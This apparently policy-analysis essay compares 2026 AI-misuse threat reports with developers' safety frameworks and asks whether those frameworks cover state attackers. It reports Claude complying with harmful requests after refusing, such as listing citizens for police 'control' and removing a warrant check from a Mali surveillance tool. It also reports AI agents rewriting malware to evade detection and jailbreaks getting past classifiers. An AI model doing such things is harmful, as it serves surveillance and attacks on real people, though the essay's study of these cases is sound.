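Four of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report come from China. The closest to traditional spying, GTG-14010, targeted Uyghurs in Syria, including members of armed units that had joined the new Syrian army. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to sort messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, pick out people who might be open to recruitment, and write to them in Syrian dialect. The operator offered money for information about the units. Claude refused some requests, including requests for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report that anyone accepted an offer.

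The other three cases involved research and writing for a police state. In GTG-14020, one operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Presbyterians, noting anything that could be used to put pressure on them. GTG-14021 covers three linked users whom Anthropic connects to local police and state security bodies. One of them got Claude to write guidance naming ten private citizens whom the authorities should "control", after Claude had refused an earlier request. Another collected details of the venues and route for a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In GTG-14022, an apparent government contractor had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials.

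None of this required a particularly capable model. Claude translated, summarised and filled in templates, which let one person do work that had taken a team. Most of the harm would depend on what the authorities did with the files, and Anthropic has little way of finding out.

Anthropic also describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that included two undergraduates and whose relationship to the state is unclear.

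### Russian espionage

GTG-20006 stole more than any other state-linked operation in the September 2026 report. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. It took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. Outside Europe, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

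The group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product began to detect the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Detecting a tool usually gains defenders time, because the attacker has to build another one. Anthropic argues that automation could, "at least in theory", let capable attackers rebuild tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

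Anthropic ranks GTG-20006 as less autonomous than some of the criminal operations in the same report because people still made each targeting decision. In several of the report's most serious break-ins, a human directed every step. A model's share of the work is therefore a poor guide to the damage. GTG-1002 automated up to 90% of its operation and achieved a handful of intrusions, while GTG-20006 kept people more involved and obtained military technology.

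Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One operator was a Russian speaker whose methods and targets also fitted Russian state espionage. Microsoft had published an account of one of the group's methods in July 2026, so another company could see at least part of the activity.

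In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that suspected Russian operators were attacking Ukrainian organisations with malware that included large amounts of harmless AI-written code to disguise the malware's purpose.

### Russian influence operations

In February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users generated posts for Rybar's own channels and for accounts with no declared connection to it. One user asked ChatGPT to edit plans for covert political campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans. It describes Rybar as a Russia-origin network but does not name a government body behind it.

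The Rybar case also suggests that AI-written text mattered less than who posted it. A user generated seven tweets with one request, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

Anthropic found more direct links to the Russian state. GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic connected the operator to Politology, an influence organisation that the SVR is thought to have taken over in late 2023. Separately, four users wrote material for Russian state media. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 2025 election. These operations reached real audiences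 because they already had broadcasters to carry their material.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an elaborate operation with a small audience. The operation promoted a supposed institute based in Israel, with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably.

A similar approach in Latin America went much further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian group that used an invented research centre to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what it published was their own research.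 According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation at Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. Although this is the OpenAI case with the highest impact rating, the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and it wrote little of the propaganda.

### North Korea

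North Korean operators used AI models to get hired, to pose as recruiters and to look for software flaws. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote technical jobs at large American companies. Claude helped them invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work. Some seemed unable to program or write professional English without it. Their salaries help fund the North Korean government in breach of international sanctions, although their employers may take them for ordinary programmers.

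UNC2970, which Google describes as backed by the North Korean government, poses as an employer. In the February 2026 edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the group used Gemini to research cybersecurity and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. The group could then use the results to write convincing messages to people who worked there. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets but did not report whether the research had helped the group fool anyone.

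By May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported that APT45, another North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. Google concluded that this gave the group a stock of attack tools that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". Unlike the job seekers, who used a model to make up for skills they lacked, APT45 already knew how to hack and used Gemini to increase its output.

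### Iran

The strongest evidence about Iran concerns surveillance of its own citizens. Anthropic banned 16 accounts in a case it calls GTG-34007. Two units used Claude to build and improve tools that fed a shared system of files on individuals, which recorded details such as their beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It analysed more than 155,000 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built a browser extension that secretly collected users' identities. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many requests for the software behind the surveillance.

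In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT42, an Iranian government-backed group, had given Gemini biographies of its targets and asked for a persona that would get them to respond. The group also used Gemini to develop malware. Anthropic's report describes another Iranian operator, GTG-30005, which compiled public information on American warships and personnel into recommendations for targeting naval forces in the region. Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities and does not report an attack based on the material.

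Anthropic reports that the operators of three more Iranian accounts worked within or for named state propaganda institutions. They used Claude to write manuals, invent personas and adapt official messages for foreign audiences. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, one operation attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND. Anthropic rated the three together at Category Three. Bot Mutiny reports that the operation in OpenAI's October case was smaller in scope but placed almost 100 articles under invented names.

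### The United Arab Emirates and Mali

The September 2026 report also links operations to governments that receive less attention as cyber threats. Anthropic has high confidence that GTG-84002, an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, was connected to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran about 300 fake social media accounts. It also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and neither speech mentioned the Emirates.

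In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that produced a file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not shut down the system, which ran on the customer's own equipment with another model.

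### Work on conventional weapons

The six conventional weapons cases Anthropic reports involve three users or groups in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic links some of them to defence institutions but does not name a government body that ordered any of the work.

| Case | Aim and result | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-87001, Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles; a test launch apparently failed | None named; Anthropic describes a "cell" in northern Yemen |
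| GTG-17001, China | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Probably a Chinese defence manufacturer seeking navy business; no specific organisation identified |
| GTG-17002, China | Software for planning attacks on air defences, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan | A defence researcher with signs of links to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences |
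| GTG-17003, China | Intelligence on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | A self-described defence intelligence writer preparing briefings for senior officials |
| GTG-27005, Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones, tested in simulation and partly on real hardware | A freelance team, "not a Russian state entity"; its claims of government funding are unverified |
| GTG-27006, Russia | Buying civilian and military goods while evading European trade controls | A self-described procurement manager whose customers probably included government and defence bodies |

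The Russian drone team shows why working on a military project is weak evidence of acting for a government. Its members trained their software on footage from Ukraine and set it to treat Russian equipment as friendly. Anthropic still concluded that they were freelancers, and found that eight of the nine accounts it linked to them did only ordinary work.

Claude did engineering work for these users, but most already had the expertise and hardware they needed. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group fielded a working weapon. Within hours of the failed launch, its members asked Claude what had gone wrong.

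### Biological research and state funding

Anthropic links four of its five biological cases to state money or state institutions. The users were working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic does "not assert that they intended harm", and it does not identify any of the cases as a weapons programme. It withheld the names of the scientists' countries and institutions.

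| Case | Research | Link to a state | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | State-sponsored grant; work planned at a military research institute | Classifiers blocked the original requests; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | None stated | Help with planning, analysis and writing, from older and weaker models |
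| 3 | How the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| 4 | Animal venoms, with medicines as the stated goal | A state-supported research programme | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to redesign them |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins, mostly described as medical research | A national public research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports that kept the substances vague |

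The first case has the most worrying connection because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated partly because of that combination. The links in the other three cases are weaker. Governments fund much of the world's ordinary biology research, so a public grant does not show that officials wanted a weapon or even knew that the researcher was using Claude. In the fifth case, the request to keep the substances vague is more suspicious than the funding.

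Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are associated with significant research of this kind and routinely get around its controls to use Claude, but not as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

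Without the names of the countries or funders, outsiders cannot tell how significant the state's role was in these cases. The cases show state-supported scientists using Claude for research with possible weapons applications, but not a government using it to develop a biological weapon.

### Grades of attribution

The companies express their confidence in several ways, and often the wording covers only part of the claim.

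| Wording | Case | Main published evidence | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High confidence" | GTG-34007, Iran | Work for state-security customers; responses to orders from senior officials | The units' association with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies |
| "Medium confidence" | GTG-14022, China | Daily briefings in official style; recommendations only a government could carry out | That a contractor did the work for government clients |
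| "Low confidence" | GTG-14010, China | Targets that match state security priorities; bids for government contracts | That the operator was a contractor and not a state agency |
| "Consistent with" | GTG-20006, Russia | A Russian-speaking operator; methods and targets; other public reporting | Agreement with what others have reported, with no stated level of confidence |
| "Linked to an individual associated with" | OpenAI's "cyber special operations" | The user's internal reports; matching activity online | A connection to Chinese law enforcement through one person |
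| "Likely originated in" | OpenAI's June 2026 cases | Prompts in simplified Chinese; work reports and police terms in the prompts | The country, and not the employer |

In the Syrian recruitment case, Anthropic states without qualification that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. Its "low confidence" applies only to whether the operator was a contractor or an official. In the case of the four Russian media workers, the "high confidence" covers only the finding that they gave their work to state-owned and state-funded outlets, which does not establish that the government told them to use Claude.

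"Likely originated in" is the weakest claim. An operator who writes in simplified Chinese could be a police officer, a contractor or a private citizen. When OpenAI had more evidence, it went further, concluding that the people behind the data centre campaign probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. For the tariff campaign, it found language typical of China's public security system but could not establish where the operators worked.

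The evidence is strongest when outsiders can find something that matches what a user revealed in conversation. One of the Chinese police user's reports mentioned a hashtag, and OpenAI found it on several platforms beside images attacking Takaichi. Another described a fake obituary for a living dissident, which journalists had reported on in 2023. These matches make it much less likely that the user invented everything, but they do not confirm the number of staff or the effect on dissidents, which the user had reasons to exaggerate when reporting to superiors.

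### The developers' changing assessment

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated hacking groups, two of them Chinese and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and debugging code. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave hackers only limited, incremental help beyond what publicly available non-AI tools already provided.

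Google Threat Intelligence Group still held a similar view two years later, writing in February 2026 that state hackers and propagandists had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Three months earlier, Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as a fundamental shift. The companies studied different users and models, and they applied different standards. Anthropic focused on how much of an attack Claude could carry out, while Google asked whether AI had given attackers new capabilities.

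By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were moving to the "industrial-scale application" of AI. It also reported the first attack code it believed had been developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw, although criminals were behind it. In September, Anthropic wrote that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its latest report. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) described a similar trend among criminal and state-sponsored attackers. Google titled the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold."

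In November 2025, Anthropic described an attack in which a model did much of the work, and presented this as a first. Selected cases show that such attacks were familiar less than a year later, but can't show how common they have become. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers did familiar things faster, against more targets and with fewer people.

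The reports' assessment of propaganda has changed much less. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group still saw no breakthrough in influence operations that used Gemini, and Anthropic found that most of the content in its September cases drew little or no genuine engagement. AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but operators still need an audience. The most successful operators had a radio station, a popular account or unwitting local staff.

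## Whether the two documents assume different adversaries

The state-linked operators in the threat reports mostly differ from the attackers that the frameworks exclude. Anthropic's exclusion and Google's recommended security levels concern attackers who try to steal model weights, whereas the reported operators used the models as customers. Much of what they did, such as spying and spreading propaganda, is also less harmful than what the frameworks address. The two kinds of document therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. But the frameworks do not state how well product safeguards would hold up against a government that worked hard to defeat them.

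### Weight theft or the product

In its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic limited the scope to "non-state threat actors" only for the protection of model weights. The safeguards on the product had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", no matter who made them. An intelligence officer who asks Claude for help with a biological weapon is therefore in scope, but the same officer trying to break into Anthropic's servers with a new method of attack is not.

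OpenAI does not exclude governments from its requirements for the product either. The Preparedness Framework lists professional hackers and terrorists as examples of malicious users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model to attack well-defended systems, and made no exception for states.

Google defines misuse as threat actors using the dangerous capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models". But it ties only its defences against theft to the RAND security levels. For deployed models, Google assesses whether threat actors are likely to get around the safeguards, without specifying how capable those actors are.

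The difference in route explains the 2025 texts well, but it matters less in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a single argument about harm through "usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". At the lowest weapons threshold, this argument has to cover only individuals and relatively small teams, whether they use the product or steal the weights. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation at that threshold. The safeguards still apply to every user.

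### The kind of harm

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers seven kinds of harm. Four of them (surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and distillation) have no capability threshold of their own in the main framework of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Surveillance is the clearest example of this mismatch. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) argues that more powerful models are making it easier for governments to spy on dissidents, journalists and human rights activists. A capability threshold would not help much, because it works best when models below a certain level are of little use to an attacker. Any competent model can translate messages and fill in a police file template, so a threshold low enough to cover these tasks would cover almost every model on the market.

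Conventional weapons are a less obvious omission. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified "new categories of threat actors", including people who used Claude to write software for missiles and armed drones. Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering this work in its threshold for automated research, which includes weapons development among the fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. But Anthropic says its tests will focus only on AI research for now, and the threshold concerns a model that can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams, which is far more than helping a few engineers with guidance software.

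The threat reports and frameworks overlap mainly on hacking. OpenAI and Google both have cyber thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has none, but the company also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law. That framework covers "cyber offense" and uses tiers to grade what a model can do.

### Severity

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety frameworks deal with "high-severity or extreme risks". OpenAI takes this to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither of the two large espionage operations, GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, is known to have caused damage on that scale.

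The damage from espionage is hard to measure, however. GTG-20006 stole a development kit for a drone's vision system while targeting Ukraine and its drone suppliers. If Russia used the material to defeat Ukrainian drones, soldiers could die. But those deaths would come months after the theft, and it would be very difficult to trace them to the help the group got from Claude. OpenAI tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, so its criteria are more likely to cover sudden catastrophes than slow losses of this kind.

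Severity also depends on whether the measure is a single operation or all the operations that a model makes possible. The Preparedness Framework suggests the second approach, since it associates its High cyber threshold with "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". On that view, GTG-1002 matters less for its handful of intrusions than as a sign that many groups could soon run similar campaigns. OpenAI's later legal framework applies its limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion to "a single incident", which would exclude most espionage, however common it became.

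The legal framework also shows how OpenAI ranks ordinary help to hackers. Its lowest cyber tier includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods, and one example is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. The second tier closely follows the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. GTG-1002 falls somewhere between the two tiers, because Claude did most of the tactical work but the operators relied mainly on existing tools and had to approve important steps.

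Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human control, but none for hacking. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the new levels but criticizes Google for not explaining what separates significant from severe harm in practice for weapons. Without that explanation, it is also hard to know how large an espionage campaign would have to be to count as severe.

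The reported cases may understate what stronger models could do for a state. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only a distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The reported hacking cases therefore provide little evidence of what a government could do if it got past those safeguards.

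### The attacker's effort

The 2025 exclusion applied to governments that "specifically target" Anthropic. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 put a lot of effort into operations against ministries, companies and embassies, but they behaved towards Anthropic as customers who were breaking its rules.

A government could also attack the product's safeguards, for example by paying a team to spend months looking for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that this takes "significant effort from experts", though its outside testers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. The need for expertise protects well against amateurs but less well against a state, which can hire experts.

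The RAND scales do not help here, since they grade attempts at theft. One of the possible safeguard tests OpenAI lists, "success per resources", could serve the same purpose. It measures how much testers achieve for the resources they use, and OpenAI suggests applying it both to attempts to defeat the model's refusals and to attempts to open accounts without detection. A result in this form could be compared with the budget of a criminal gang or an intelligence agency.

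Developers have not agreed on a way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a framework for this, partly so that companies and governments could discuss the risks in the same terms. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with other companies on a common rating system.

Some safeguards depend on who the user appears to be. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from some of its classifiers after checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. These checks should stop a lone impostor, but a government may pass them more easily because it can supply a real laboratory with a research record. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt organisations and can switch the classifiers back on.

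### Five cases compared with the frameworks

The table applies the companies' current frameworks to five cases. All five involved misuse through the product, which every framework covers, so the table has no column for the attack route. "In" under harm means the framework has a threshold for that type of harm. A note marks cases where the known damage seems too small to meet the threshold.

| Case | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google's Frontier Safety Framework |
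|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | Harm out: no cyber threshold, so the policy specifies no attacker | Actor in: the cyber thresholds apply to any user. Harm in by type, but far below "severe" | Actor in: the cyber level applies to any user. Harm in by type, but probably below "severe scale" |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Harm out, for the same reason | Actor in. Harm in by type; large thefts, but no known damage on the required scale | Actor in. Harm in by type, but probably below "severe scale" |
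| Russian influence operation in Latin America, using an invented research centre | Harm out: no threshold for persuasion | Harm out: OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 | Actor in. Harm probably out: the manipulation level concerns people who interact with the model |
| North Korean remote workers | Harm out: no threshold for employment fraud | Harm out, for the same reason | Harm out, for the same reason |
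| Chikungunya research planned at a military institute | Actor out at the lower weapons threshold, which concerns people with basic training; in at the higher one, which concerns well-resourced teams. Harm in only if the work could lead to a catastrophic weapon | Actor out at High, which concerns novices; in at Critical, which concerns experts. Harm in only if the work could lead to a highly dangerous new threat | Actor unclear: the threshold concerns "low to medium resourced actors". Harm in only if the work could add to harm "at severe scale" |

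The type or scale of the harm usually determines whether a case falls outside a framework. In the biological case, the user's expertise also matters. None of the three companies excludes a case because the user works for a government.

That case also shows that a threshold based on novices can lead to protection against experts. Anthropic designed its lower weapons threshold around people with basic training, and a scientist at a military institute has far more than that. But once a model has the safeguards, they apply to the scientist too. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the original requests, although Claude later helped edit research documents. The danger is that a model might help experts a great deal before it helps novices enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's higher one address experts, but both require the model to enable much more.

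Google defines its manipulation threshold narrowly, by a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". The Latin American operation targeted people who read articles on a website or in the press, most of whom probably never talked to a chatbot. OpenAI's legal framework fits this operation better because it explicitly covers influence operations, although it sets no tiers for them.

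The North Korean workers are out of scope as long as they work for other companies. If one of them got a remote job at an AI developer, the developer would have a state-compromised employee, a type of attacker that Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly excluded. The scheme would need little change, since it already involves false identities and technical interviews. Google's recommended measures include identity and background checks for staff with sensitive access, which might catch such a worker, although Google does not present them as a defence against states.

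### State attacks on the developers

In *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, a February 2026 post introducing that month's threat report, Google said it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. It had seen frequent distillation attempts, which it attributed to private-sector entities around the world.

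The word "directly" matters because the same threat report described government-backed groups using Gemini, which Google evidently did not count as an attack on the model. Google's statement therefore supports the distinction between the two routes. By early 2026, the company had often seen state hackers use its product but not attack its models.

The statement covers only what Google had observed by then. A government may have tried to steal weights from Google or another developer without Google noticing, or may have tried in the months since. A successful theft might also stay secret, as many of RAND's experts said most highly resourced state attacks do.

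OpenAI had already reported, in October 2024, that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails with malicious attachments to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's security systems stopped the emails sent to company addresses, and the company banned ChatGPT accounts that the group was using for hacking research. The same group thus targeted the developer and misused its product, although the emails do not show that it was seeking model weights.

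SweetSpecter's emails would also have been hard to classify under Anthropic's 2025 standard. The group targeted OpenAI's staff specifically, which suggests an out-of-scope attack, but phishing is a familiar technique, not the sort of novel attack Anthropic gave as an example. A developer that could not stop such an email would also be vulnerable to ordinary criminals.

Restricting access to a model's capabilities may give governments more reason to steal its weights. OpenAI, for example, initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Earlier state hackers could get much of what they wanted by signing up for an account, so past experience may be a poor guide to the risk of theft.

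### The case that there is no conflict

The simplest defence of the companies is that their exclusions concern theft of model weights, while the threat reports concern use of the product. This fits Anthropic's 2025 documents, in which only the security standard excludes state attackers by name. It also fits the five cases, none of which involves stolen weights or tests a defence against theft.

On this view, GTG-1002 does not disprove Anthropic's security claim, which concerned theft of its model. Anthropic had said it was not trying to stop a determined government from stealing the model. GTG-1002, a Chinese group, then misused the model without stealing it.

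The argument has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic's 2025 policy also summarised its product safeguards as protection against non-state attackers, which blurs the distinction the defence depends on. Second, Anthropic's stated reason for excluding states was that it expected the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, and that reason applies equally whether they steal the model or use it through an account. If a model is useful to state hackers through an account, a stolen copy would be at least as useful, because no company would be watching and banning them.

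This second weakness matters more for theft of the model than for the product. GTG-1002 showed that a government could have a reason to steal Claude for hacking, though it did not show that Anthropic's security had failed. The 2025 policy had not treated that possibility as a reason to require stronger security.

### The case that frameworks are a minimum

All three companies describe their frameworks as only part of their safety and security work. Google says its overall security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels and that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter safeguards. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms that don't meet its definition of severe. Anthropic calls its policy "only one part of our overall approach to safety" and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research on societal impacts.

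Under this division of labour, a framework deals with rare catastrophes before release, and the threat team deals with everyday abuse afterwards. Companies have good reasons for this. A police force can use translation against dissidents, so if every form of state misuse could hold up a release, companies could hardly release a model that translates. Investigators can also look at how a particular person uses an ordinary ability, which tests before release cannot show.

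The division is not complete, because the frameworks also rely on monitoring to prevent catastrophes. Under its framework, OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. The second claim depends on investigators and automated systems finding the right accounts in time. Threat reports can therefore provide evidence about a framework's safety claims even when the cases they describe are not severe enough to count under the framework.

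However, outsiders cannot verify a promise that a company usually does more than its minimum. Google says its security "may commonly exceed" the baseline but does not specify when or by how much, and the statement concerns the protection of weights, not the product. In a review, the GovAI team member praises Google's new security level but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". A minimum is useful to the public mainly for what it guarantees. A company may do substantially more, but it can stop doing so without breaking the framework.

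### The case that a gap remains

States are known to have used the products, but the three companies' main frameworks do not specify how much state effort the product safeguards can withstand. Google grades its defences against theft by the type of attacker they should stop but does not grade its product safeguards this way. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic considered attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" but did not specify whether a government's resources counted as realistic. Its current policy recommends resistance to well-resourced attackers only at the higher thresholds.

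The companies have published some test results, but not in a form that answers this question. In OpenAI's tests, which used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a government can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would work would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%.

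That calculation exaggerates the risk in one way, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defences. Classifiers may block an answer that the model would have given, and repeated attempts may get the account banned. The calculation may also understate the risk, because expert attackers could devise better jailbreaks than those in the test. A reader therefore cannot judge from the 91.5% figure alone how a state would fare.

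The companies could reply that their safeguards depend on what is requested, whoever requests it. A classifier that detects instructions for making a pathogen should block them whether the user is a student or a military officer. This is a good reply if the two users differ only in who employs them, but it is less convincing if one has a team of specialists, a supply of new accounts and months to work, because a safeguard that stops casual attempts may fail against sustained ones.

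Developers could also reply that their frameworks commit them to preventing only severe harm, and that governments capable of causing it often do not need a chatbot. This is plausible for a state with an established nuclear or biological weapons programme. It is less convincing for hacking, where a model's main contribution may be to let an experienced team attack many more targets. It also doesn't apply to governments that have money but little expertise, since they might get that expertise from a good model.

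The argument about states is an inference from the companies' texts and has no well-known advocate. The closest published objection is in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which faults OpenAI for specifying no level of assurance for its safeguards, but that complaint would apply to every kind of attacker. The review of Google's framework says Google should better explain its governance and use of outside experts, but it does not object to the limit on state attackers.

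The same information is missing for criminals and terrorists, but the gap matters more for states because they can spend more on defeating a safeguard. A company could narrow the gap without making an ambitious promise by reporting how long a skilled team with a stated budget needed to get dangerous help, and whether the company's monitors noticed.

### The sentences that come closest to conflict

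No sentence in the companies' frameworks flatly contradicts one in their threat reports. Two statements by Anthropic come closest. In 2025 its policy excluded targeted attacks by states on the model's weights because testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Later that year, Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude represented "a fundamental shift" in how such attackers use AI.

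If "harm" includes espionage, the two statements are very hard to reconcile, because Claude did most of the tactical work in an operation that broke into several organisations, and that looks like a meaningful increase in ability. If "harm" means only the catastrophic weapons and AI research risks for which the policy had thresholds, the statements can both be true. The policy's structure supports this narrower meaning, because the testing it required compared a model with those thresholds. But the sentence does not include that limit, and a reader could easily take it as a claim that Claude was of little use to governments.

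Anthropic's 2025 policy summarized its two standards as protection against "misuse and model-weight theft by non-state adversaries." This fits poorly with the policy's Deployment Standard, which required safeguards to resist persistent misuse and did not exclude misuse by states. The tension is within the policy and does not depend on Anthropic's threat reports.

Google avoids a similar conflict by acknowledging that well-resourced state actors might want a model that is good at hacking. Its threat reports confirm this interest, but they do not contradict its decision to recommend security designed for non-state attackers, because Google based that decision on defenders' ability to adapt. OpenAI's requirement that Astra's safeguards prevent attacks by malicious actors is the one that future evidence could most easily undermine. A confirmed case of a government using Astra to break into a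 well-defended critical system would count directly against it, because the requirement has no exclusion for such a case.

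## Why the line between state and other attackers is hard to draw

Anthropic's 2025 security standard required protection against criminal hackers, but not against governments that specifically targeted the company. A developer has to consider which attackers it must stop when it designs its defences, and after a break-in, someone has to decide whether the attacker was one the developer had promised to stop. Evidence from 2026 suggests that deciding this after a break-in is becoming very difficult, because an attacker's skill, employer and account are all less reliable clues than they used to be.

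### Skill as a clue

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who was behind an operation. Investigators have long treated sophisticated hacking as a sign of government involvement. Anthropic pointed to a political activist, several criminals and the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, each of whom had run sustained campaigns against many victims. Such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

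The activist, a lone French speaker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. Claude helped the activist write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the attack worked against at least four sites. In another break-in, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. An investigator who saw only the new flaw and the stolen political data might well have suspected an intelligence service.

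Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how often an attacker's skill is a misleading sign of state backing. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers broader evidence from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This selection probably favours accounts that did a lot. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

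Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They added these instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

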